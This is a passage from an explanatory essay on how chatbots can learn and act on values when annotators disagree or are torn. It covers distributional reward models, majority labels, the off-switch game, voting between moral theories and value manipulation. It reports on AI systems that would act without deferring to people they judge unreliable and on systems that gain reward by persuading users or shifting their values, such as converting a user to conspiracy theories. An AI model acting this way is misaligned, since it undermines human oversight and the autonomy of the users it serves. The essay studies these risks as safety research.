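where Φ again turns a number into a probability using the normal distribution. Suppose A's average score is higher by 1. If both spreads are 0.5, the formula gives A a probability of 0.92. If both are 2, it gives 0.64, and the model can attribute the closer vote to varied opinions without shrinking the difference between the averages.

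The researchers tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had been told to choose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The reward model was not given these instructions. When it was trained on only one kind of comparison, differences between replies accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77 per cent for harmlessness. When it was trained on both kinds together, the figure fell to 53 per cent, so the method had detected that the model lacked relevant information.

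The spread also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. On a set of jailbreaks, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful reply higher 25 per cent of the time. Another version of the distributional model, which scored each reply by the bottom 1 per cent of its range, did so 13 per cent of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent.

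To find pairs on which people are split, Zhang and colleagues trained distributional models on every annotator's answer, including ties and the distinction between slight and significant preferences. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen split pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed one, where guessing gives 0.5. Bradley–Terry models, with a small score gap taken as a sign of disagreement, scored 0.44 to 0.49. The best distributional models reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, a gain of about 0.16 on each. However, a method with an AUROC of 0.62 still ranks the two pairs wrongly almost four times in ten.

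The size of a spread is also hard to interpret. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The same problem makes β impossible to estimate from comparisons alone. They solve this by adding two fixed quality thresholds and recording whether each reply exceeds them. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and +1, and reply A exceeds the lower one in 84 per cent of judgements and the higher one in 50 per cent. A normal distribution fits those figures only if A's average is 1 and its spread is 2.

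Fang and colleagues trained models on MultiPref and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons with known answers. Accuracy was 72 per cent for a Bradley–Terry model with soft labels, 73 per cent for a distributional model without thresholds, and 78 to 82 per cent for distributional models with thresholds. On a second benchmark, the threshold version that scored 80 per cent on RewardBench did slightly worse than the Bradley–Terry model. The threshold judgements came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek's language models, not from people. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a capable model's extra guidance, and the spreads partly reflect how machines grade replies.

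Even if we measured the spread of scores perfectly, we could not tell from it whether the variation is between people or within them. Reply A would get the same wide range of scores from annotators with opposing convictions as from annotators who were each conflicted.

### What anonymous answers can't reveal

Since the Borda count ignores how much people care, a designer might prefer to train on the average value of each reply across the population. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover even the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. Their proof covers people who always choose the option they value more. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to a broad class of noisy choosers, including those who follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Three populations illustrate the difficulty:

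| Population | Choose A | Give the same answer twice | Average lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone values A more by 0.41 | 60% | 52% | +0.41 |
| 70% value A more by 1.79, 30% value B more by 6.9 | 60% | 83% | −0.82 |
| 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B | 60% | 100% | could be either sign |

With one anonymous answer per person, the three are indistinguishable, although B has the higher average value in the second row.

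Shirali and colleagues also showed that if the data record which answers came from the same person, a system can estimate how much values vary between people and approximately correct the training for it. The estimate relies on the same logic as the repeat rate but doesn't require exact repeats. The system can learn how one person's answers to different questions are related, then infer what would happen if the same question came up twice.

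A more demanding option is to have every type of person label every pair. Suppose there are two types, and one values A more by 1 while the other values B more by 3. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, both choose A 3.5 per cent of the time and both choose B 25.6 per cent of the time. The ratio of these figures is 0.135, and its natural logarithm is −2, which is the sum of A's leads for the two types (1 and −3). A's average lead is therefore −1.

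This calculation uses only the unanimous answers and discards the other 71 per cent. Shirali and colleagues prove that methods like DPO, which train the chatbot directly on comparisons, cannot avoid this waste. If there are more than three types of people, such a method must ignore every pair on which the types disagree to be guaranteed to find the right answer with enough data. Designers who know each annotator's type can avoid the waste by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores.

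The impossibility also applies to a single person who is torn between moral views. The views take the place of the types of people, the person's credences in those views take the place of population shares, and the average value becomes expected choiceworthiness. If an annotator consults one view at a time, we can infer their credences from their clicks, but not how much is at stake according to each view. Linking answers from the same person doesn't help much here, because the annotator may think about safety when answering one question and about autonomy when answering the next.

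A record of the reason for each answer would help. In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) group answers, rather than people, by the values behind them, using written explanations or an established list of human values. Each group gets its own adjustment to the scores and its own level of noise in the Bradley–Terry formula. A click on A "because a fall could kill her" and a click on B "because it's her life" could then go into different groups, even if they came from the same annotator. They report better predictions than methods that ignore values. But when they group answers by written explanations, their tests also use the explanation behind the answer that the model has to predict. A chatbot choosing a reply for a new user has no such explanation, so its designers would still have to decide how much weight to give each group.

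### More than one acceptable reply

A 60–40 vote can also come from people who would have been happy with either reply. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that standard training treats the most popular reply as the only acceptable one. Their example is the question of when Malaysia became independent. Both 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia, are legitimate answers, but training towards a single winner would suppress one of them.

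Twenty Malaysians judged replies to prompts about local issues such as religion, language and work. Each prompt came with three replies, and three participants marked each reply as acceptable or not and explained why. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79 per cent), at least two replies were each acceptable to a majority. In 70 per cent of cases, a participant accepted more than one reply to the same prompt. For example, on a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a reply with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that balanced moral principle against career obligations.

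The 79 per cent figure is weaker evidence of consensus than it sounds. Participants marked 625 of 963 replies as acceptable, or 65 per cent. If each judgement were random and independent, with that same chance of approval, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have at least two replies with majority support. With only three judges per prompt, the test can't distinguish shared standards from general leniency. Under a stricter test, 21.5 per cent of prompts had at least two replies with unanimous support, against about 18 per cent expected by chance.

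The individual judgements are more informative because they show that many people accept several replies when the form allows it, which a forced choice would hide. But people can accept two replies and still prefer one, and a lower score from a reward model does not mean that a reply is unacceptable. An annotator who finds both replies about the frail parent acceptable may not be torn between them.

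### The case for majority labels

Developers still use majority labels, partly because voting corrects many mistakes when a question has a right answer and annotators err independently. Under those conditions, three annotators who are each right 80 per cent of the time produce a correct majority about 90 per cent of the time. Voting also limits the influence of careless annotators and of people with extreme views. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

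The alternatives don't reliably perform better. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, trained models to detect sexism in Arabic YouTube comments, each labelled by three native speakers of its dialect. Soft labels left overall performance about the same. They brought the models' predictions closer to the annotators' judgements on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones. Neither soft labels nor separate predictions for each annotator reliably identified which comments were contested.

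*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports a similar result for posts that annotators had labelled as hateful or offensive. Soft labels did not significantly improve performance on disputed posts, and a model that predicted each annotator separately did worst on them. But that model was less confident when it was wrong, with an average confidence of 0.50 in its errors on the boundary between hateful and offensive, compared with 0.71 for the model trained on majority labels.

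Accuracy is a poor test of whether a method preserves disagreement. If 60 per cent of people choose reply A, a system that always predicts A will be right 60 per cent of the time, and no system that sees only the two replies can do better. A system that correctly estimates the 60/40 split scores no higher. The argument from independent mistakes also assumes that there is a right answer for the annotators to miss, which is in doubt when they disagree about autonomy.

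Majority labels can also exaggerate how decided people are. Suppose 60 per cent of the population favours A's side in many pairs like the one about the frail parent, and five random annotators vote on each pair. A's side will win the majority in about 68 per cent of the pairs. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the majority labels will give a score gap of 0.77, almost twice the 0.41 it would give if trained on the individual answers. The exaggeration grows as more annotators vote on each pair.

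The most favourable evidence for keeping every answer comes from Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot replies, then used the toxicity ratings to train seven language models in five different ways:

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity after training |
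|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 per cent more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging did nearly as well, and an average doesn't show who disagreed with whom, so the benefit may come mostly from using the full five-point scale. Requiring unanimity probably did badly in part because raters disagreed on 85 per cent of replies, which left little to train on. Reducing toxicity is also a different goal from representing people's values faithfully, and GPT-4o-mini, not the participants, measured the toxicity.

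Developers who store every answer with an anonymous code for the annotator can compute majority labels at any time. They can also check whether the same people are repeatedly in the minority. They can't recover individual answers from a dataset that contains only the majority labels.

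## How a system should act on values it learned from uncertain people

Keeping every annotator's answer preserves the doubt in the data, but a chatbot still has to write one reply. Suppose a user asks about their own frail parent, and the chatbot's estimate of the user's values is exactly right. The user has credence 0.6 in welfare, which favours reply A, and credence 0.4 in autonomy, which favours reply B. On each view, the better reply is worth 10 and the other is worth 0. The chatbot could also write reply C, a compromise that suggests a fall alarm, daily visits from a carer and revisiting the question in a month.

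### Copying, averaging and caution

The chatbot could copy the user's spread of answers, writing A six times in ten and B four times in ten. Over many conversations, this keeps the less favoured view in circulation. But each user sees a single confident reply and can't tell that another attempt might have produced the opposite advice. Copying is also worse than always writing A by the user's own standards:

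| What the chatbot does | Value if welfare is right | Value if autonomy is right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes A 60% of the time, B 40% | 6 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Always writes A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Writes C, if C is worth 5 on both views | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Writes C, if C is worth 7 on both views | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A chatbot that maximizes the average writes A, unless C is worth more than 6 on both views. This is what a user who maximizes expected choiceworthiness would want. But the user never learns that the decision was close, and the calculation depends on how much is at stake on each view, which the chatbot can't learn from choices alone. Maximizing the average also inherits the problem of fanaticism.

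A system may need to be cautious because its reward model had too little data or because the people it learned from were torn. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways of measuring how uncertain a reward model's scores are, such as training several versions and checking how much their scores vary. It describes how developers can then lower the scores of uncertain replies or leave those replies out of training. This helps stop a chatbot from exploiting the reward model's errors, but it addresses uncertainty that comes from too little data. If a million answers split 60 to 40, every version would learn a score gap of about 0.41 and the penalty would almost vanish, even though the annotators would be as torn as before.

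The chatbot could instead be cautious about the moral views themselves, and choose the reply whose worst outcome is least bad. It would then write C even if C is worth only 5, because A might be worth nothing. For this user that seems reasonable, since it loses one unit on average. But the rule ignores credences, so the chatbot would also write C for a user who is 99 per cent sure of welfare, losing 4.9 units on average.

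Presenting both sides leaves the decision with the user and accurately shows that the question has more than one side. It works best for someone who has thought of only one. A user who is torn already knows both and may learn nothing new. Giving each view equal space can also mislead when the user's credences in them are 95 and 5 percent. And a user whose parent is lying on the floor after a fall needs to be told to call for help, not given both sides.

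### The assistance game

The chatbot could also ask before it acts. Researchers study this option with assistance games, in which a person and a machine share one goal but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to learn it from the person's behaviour.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known example. A robot is considering an action but isn't sure whether the person would like the result. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

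Suppose the robot is an assistant that can book the parent a place in a care home. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to booking being worth +10 to the user and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Doing nothing is worth 0. Booking at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the user knows which value is right and will approve a good booking and stop a bad one, waiting for the user to decide has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

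Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly by their own preferences, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. In their examples, the advantage of waiting grows as the robot becomes less certain and shrinks as the action's expected value moves away from zero.

People make mistakes, however. If the user makes the right decision with probability q, whichever way the truth lies, waiting is worth

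0.6 × 10 × q − 0.4 × 10 × (1 − q) = 10q − 4

This is more than 2 only if q is above 0.6. A robot that wants the best result for the user should therefore defer only if the user is more reliable than its own best guess. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

Now suppose the robot is certain that booking is worth +10. Acting at once is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10q, so waiting is worse if there is any chance that the user will make a mistake. Benavoli and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their game, the person first sends the robot a set of choices, from which the robot estimates how much the person values each option. If the person is imperfectly rational, the robot remains under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about the person's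 values. Even then, the robot will act alone if it estimates that the person is too unreliable.

The result was checked in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's values never deferred. Robots that also tracked the uncertainty in their estimate made broadly similar decisions to one another, even when they used quite rough approximations. An ordinary reward model is like the first robot, because it gives each reply a single number.

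The proof applies to a machine that calculates for itself whether asking is worthwhile. Today's chatbots can still ask questions, because developers can train them to, whatever their reward models represent. A machine that does the calculation would also include the burden of interrupting people. If each question causes the user 5 units of annoyance in the care-home example, even a perfectly reliable user is no longer worth consulting, since 6 − 5 is less than 2. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value their supervisory role shouldn't penalize a machine for asking.

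### Deferring to someone who is also unsure

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows, at least roughly, what they want. The user with the frail parent doesn't know whether welfare or autonomy should take priority. If the assistant asks whether to book the place, it may learn nothing new from the answer.

What deferring achieves depends on what the user can add:

| The user | Value of waiting | Value of booking at once |
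|---|---|---|
| Weighs both views and always approves | 2 | 2 |
| Picks a view at random and approves 60% of the time | 1.2 | 2 |
| Thinks it over and gets it right 80% of the time | 4 | 2 |

In the second row, the user's answer is unrelated to which view is correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, in a different setting, that if the person's decision is random with respect to the action's value, the robot can always do at least as well by acting or by switching itself off as by deferring to the person.

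The first row assumes that the assistant has the user's credences exactly right, which is unlikely because credences are hard to infer. Suppose the assistant thinks the user's credence in welfare is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.4. On the user's own weighing, booking is then either 4 better or 2 worse than the alternative, so booking at once is worth 1 on average. If the assistant waits for approval, a user who weighs the views correctly will approve only in the first case, so waiting is worth 2 on average. Here the user doesn't know which moral view is right but does know how strongly they lean, so the assistant can find out by asking. The user may also know facts that the assistant lacks, such as what the parent said about care homes ten years ago.

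This arithmetic leaves out some reasons to defer. The user will have to explain the decision to the parent and live with it, and many people would object to an assistant that made it for them even if it chose well. A machine that overrides people because they seem torn would also do great harm if it mistook a settled view for a wavering one. Forcing people to choose between options they find incomparable makes that mistake more likely.

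Benavoli and colleagues' remedy is to let people say that two options are incomparable and to give the robot a separate value for each thing the person cares about. Deferring to a rational person is then never worse on every count than acting alone. But their model also assumes that the person keeps the status quo unless the new option is better on all counts. Deferring to a torn person is therefore not neutral, because it favors their current situation. The frail parent would stay at home, which favors autonomy. If the parent were already in a care home and wanted to leave, the same rule would keep them there.

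Supervision could also rest on a rule instead of a calculation. Benavoli and colleagues propose that an instruction to shut down should take strict priority over everything else the machine is doing. A large fixed bonus for obeying wouldn't be enough, because the gains from finishing many tasks could outweigh it. The rule works for shutting down because the instruction is clear. It would be much harder to apply to "respect the parent's wishes", which the parent may express differently from one day to the next.

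### Voting between moral views

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, studied machines that have to act on several moral views without anyone to ask. They trained software agents to move around a small grid in which a runaway trolley is about to hit some people. The agents had credences in two theories. A utilitarian theory counted everyone harmed, and a duty-based theory counted only harm that the agent caused. In one version, the agent had three options:

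| Option | Utilitarian value | Duty-based value |
|---|---|---|
| Let the trolley hit X people | −X | 0 |
| Divert it towards two other people | −2 | −1 |
| Push a large man into its path | −1 | −4 |

With ten people on the track and a credence of 0.5 in each theory, the three options have expected values of −5, −1.5 and −2.5, so an agent that maximizes expected choiceworthiness chooses the second, diverting the trolley. But if we multiply the duty-based theory's numbers by ten, which changes only their units, the agent chooses the first, doing nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore looked for methods in which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on its units.

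In Nash voting, each theory has the same budget of votes to spend over a run, and its credence determines how much each vote counts. A separate program for each theory learns how to spend the budget. When there was a single dilemma, each program learned to spend everything on its theory's first choice, so the theory with more credence always won, however many people were on the track. Diverting the trolley was neither theory's first choice, so the agent never did it, apart from minor glitches. In our example, a chatbot using this method would never write reply C.

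Both failures became less severe when the programs had less information. If a second dilemma with unknown stakes followed the first, the programs saved some votes when little was at stake in the first. If they were trained without information about which theory they would face, the agent occasionally compromised. But training was often unstable.

The other method adapts MacAskill and colleagues' variance voting. The programs can't vote tactically, because each theory's vote is its actual preference divided by how widely its values typically vary. This made the agent sensitive to stakes and willing to compromise. But when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button, worth −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the duty-based one, the agent became much less willing to divert the trolley, even though neither theory ever favoured pressing the button.

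A simplified, one-step version of the basic dilemma shows why. Diverting the trolley harms one person and has a value of −1 on both theories. Suppose the number of people on the track is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10, and each theory has a credence of 0.5. Without the button, the agent diverts the trolley to save seven people or more. With the button, the utilitarian values vary about 50 times as widely as before and the duty-based values only nine times as widely, so a difference of a few lives hardly counts, and the agent would divert the trolley only to save 33 people or more.

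That matters for chatbots, which can generate many candidate replies. Adding an appalling reply that every view rejects could change which of the sensible replies is chosen. Ecoffet and Lehman don't recommend either method over the other, and a theorem in voting theory suggests that no method of this kind can avoid every such flaw. Their experiments are also very different from giving real advice, since they wrote the theories' values by hand and fixed the credences in advance. However, they trained their agents on a wide range of credences, which would be useful in practice because a designer could later change the credences to suit a different person without retraining.

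### Adjusting credences to the situation

A person's credences may also suit some situations better than others. Szabo and Modgil suggest lowering a robot's credence in utilitarianism when it has no time to predict consequences. They also suggest giving rules less credence in situations that the people who wrote them never foresaw, such as when an ambulance needs to enter a park where vehicles are banned. A demanding theory may also deserve less credence when a new option makes a heroic sacrifice unnecessary.

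They offer a second formula that takes the smaller of a theory's credence and its reliability factor, instead of multiplying them, and then rescales. Suppose the chatbot knows almost nothing about the parent's health, so its designers give welfare a factor of 0.1 when judging A and leave everything else unchanged. Multiplying cuts the credence in welfare from 0.6 to 0.13 for that reply, so A's total falls from 6 to 1.3. B's total is still 4, so the chatbot writes B. Taking the smaller number gives a credence of 0.2, and the chatbot still writes B. A milder factor of 0.7 would reduce the credence to 0.51 under the first formula and leave it at 0.6 under the second.

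Szabo and Modgil don't claim that people adjust their credences like this, or that machines should use these particular formulas. With either formula, the chatbot could still choose a reply that every theory ranks lower. That would be hard to defend to a user who reasonably asked why it gave advice that every view they hold opposes. When the problem is missing facts, the chatbot would do better to ask how often the parent has fallen.

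### Helping people think further

Everything so far treats the user's uncertainty as fixed, but the user may want to reduce it. Most of Theisen's participants hoped to learn more about their own views. For this user, as for Alice in the earlier example, finding out which view is right would be worth up to 4 units. No method of combining the two views can gain as much unless it finds a much better compromise.

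Szabo and Modgil imagine such a conversation. Sally asks an assistant to plan a holiday and prefers Malaga to Lanzarote because the trip has a smaller carbon footprint. The assistant reminds her that she has usually insisted on good-value hotels, which favours Lanzarote. Sally replies that she will hardly be in the hotel, so sustainability matters more this time. In answering, she works out something about her values, and the assistant learns it along with her reason.

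*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes a related method called Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Participants reflect on the values that should guide the answer, then judge whether someone would become wiser by following one value instead of another. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the process made participants wiser.

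### Values that are easier to satisfy

A system that helps people think can also change their views. Suppose developers train the chatbot to maximize users' satisfaction after a conversation. A user might value reply A at 10 instead of 6 because they found a good reason to put safety first, or because the chatbot used flattery or a one-sided story to persuade them to stop worrying about autonomy. The satisfaction score rises by 4 in both cases, so developers can't use it to tell insight from persuasion, and persuasion may be easier to produce.

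*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories that he doesn't want to see. He rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. His ratings over three steps add up to +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him.

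The obvious fix is to keep using Bob's original values, but this can lock people into views they would have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for a system whose users change, and find a flaw in each. Five of them are especially relevant to a torn user:

| Whose judgement the system tries to satisfy | What could go wrong with the frail parent |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | The chatbot gains by making the user easier to please |
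| The user's at the end | Any persuasion counts as a success if it works |
| The user's at the start | The chatbot holds the user to doubts they might have resolved |
| The user's as it would have developed without the chatbot | The chatbot can't help the user reach a better view |
| Every judgement the user might come to hold | The chatbot may be unable to do anything |

Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to the second row, because annotators judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. They also show that making a system more short-sighted doesn't reliably prevent such influence. It rules out slow persuasion, but some kinds of influence, such as clickbait, earn reward immediately.

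The last row is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The system may influence someone only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of values the person could end up with. Reply A fails this test, because a user who came to put autonomy first would regret it. Reply C passes if an alarm and daily visits improve on the present arrangement by both standards. Carroll and colleagues admit that the test often rules out everything except inaction. It still protects a torn user, because it stops the chatbot from settling the question by changing the user's values.

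A system can influence people without a bad training goal or any attempt to persuade them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some participants first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to act as thinking partners, without recommending an action or arguing for any value. The other participants read a fixed list of AI-generated considerations.

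Compared with the readers, people who had a conversation moved towards personal goals and away from social ones on a standard questionnaire about values. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points, a small to medium effect, and occurred mainly because they gave more weight to personal advancement. It had largely disappeared by the next task. A temporary shift can still matter if the user with the frail parent books the care home that afternoon. They might give slightly more weight to their own career when deciding, although the study measured general priorities and not decisions of this kind.

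Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues, in which five-minute chats with a chatbot told to change people's moral judgements had effects that lasted two weeks. Neutral chats had no effect, yet participants found both kinds of chatbot about equally likeable and convincing. Participants' opinions of the chatbots didn't predict how far their values moved, so asking users whether a conversation felt balanced won't reveal this kind of influence.

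A designer who wants a chatbot to support reflection could ask users a week after a conversation whether they still endorse their decision and can explain it in their own words, and train the chatbot on those answers rather than on satisfaction at the end of the conversation. This would still miss persuasion that lasts, so the designer should also check whether users who start out equally torn all move toward the same decision.

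### What developers tell their models

Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic had written a new constitution for its chatbot, Claude, replacing a list of principles from 2023. Anthropic says in its summary that it wants Claude to show skill and judgement in real decisions, "including in the context of moral uncertainty and disagreement". The constitution treats ethics as an open field of inquiry and suggests that Claude can aim for "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions". The newsletter essay *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’* quotes this passage and criticizes it for giving too little firm guidance.

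The complaint has some merit. Calibrated uncertainty determines how confident a model should be, but not whether it should average, compromise or ask. It also concerns the model's credences, which may differ from the user's. If Claude had credence 0.8 in autonomy and the user had 0.4, a designer would have to decide whose uncertainty the reply should reflect.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. When OpenAI announced the 2025 version, it said that models should answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully without promoting an agenda. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists more specific rules from that version, including taking an objective point of view, presenting perspectives from across the spectrum of opinion, asking clarifying questions when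 appropriate, expressing uncertainty and avoiding sycophancy. These rules are closer to an approach of presenting both sides and asking questions, whereas Anthropic's summary relies more on the model's judgement.

Guidelines describe what a developer wants, but training may produce something else. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match its constitution. Preference training can work against both companies' aims because models trained on forced choices rarely express indecision. If annotators who compare replies about the frail parent prefer the more confident one, the chatbot will learn to sound sure, regardless of the guidelines.
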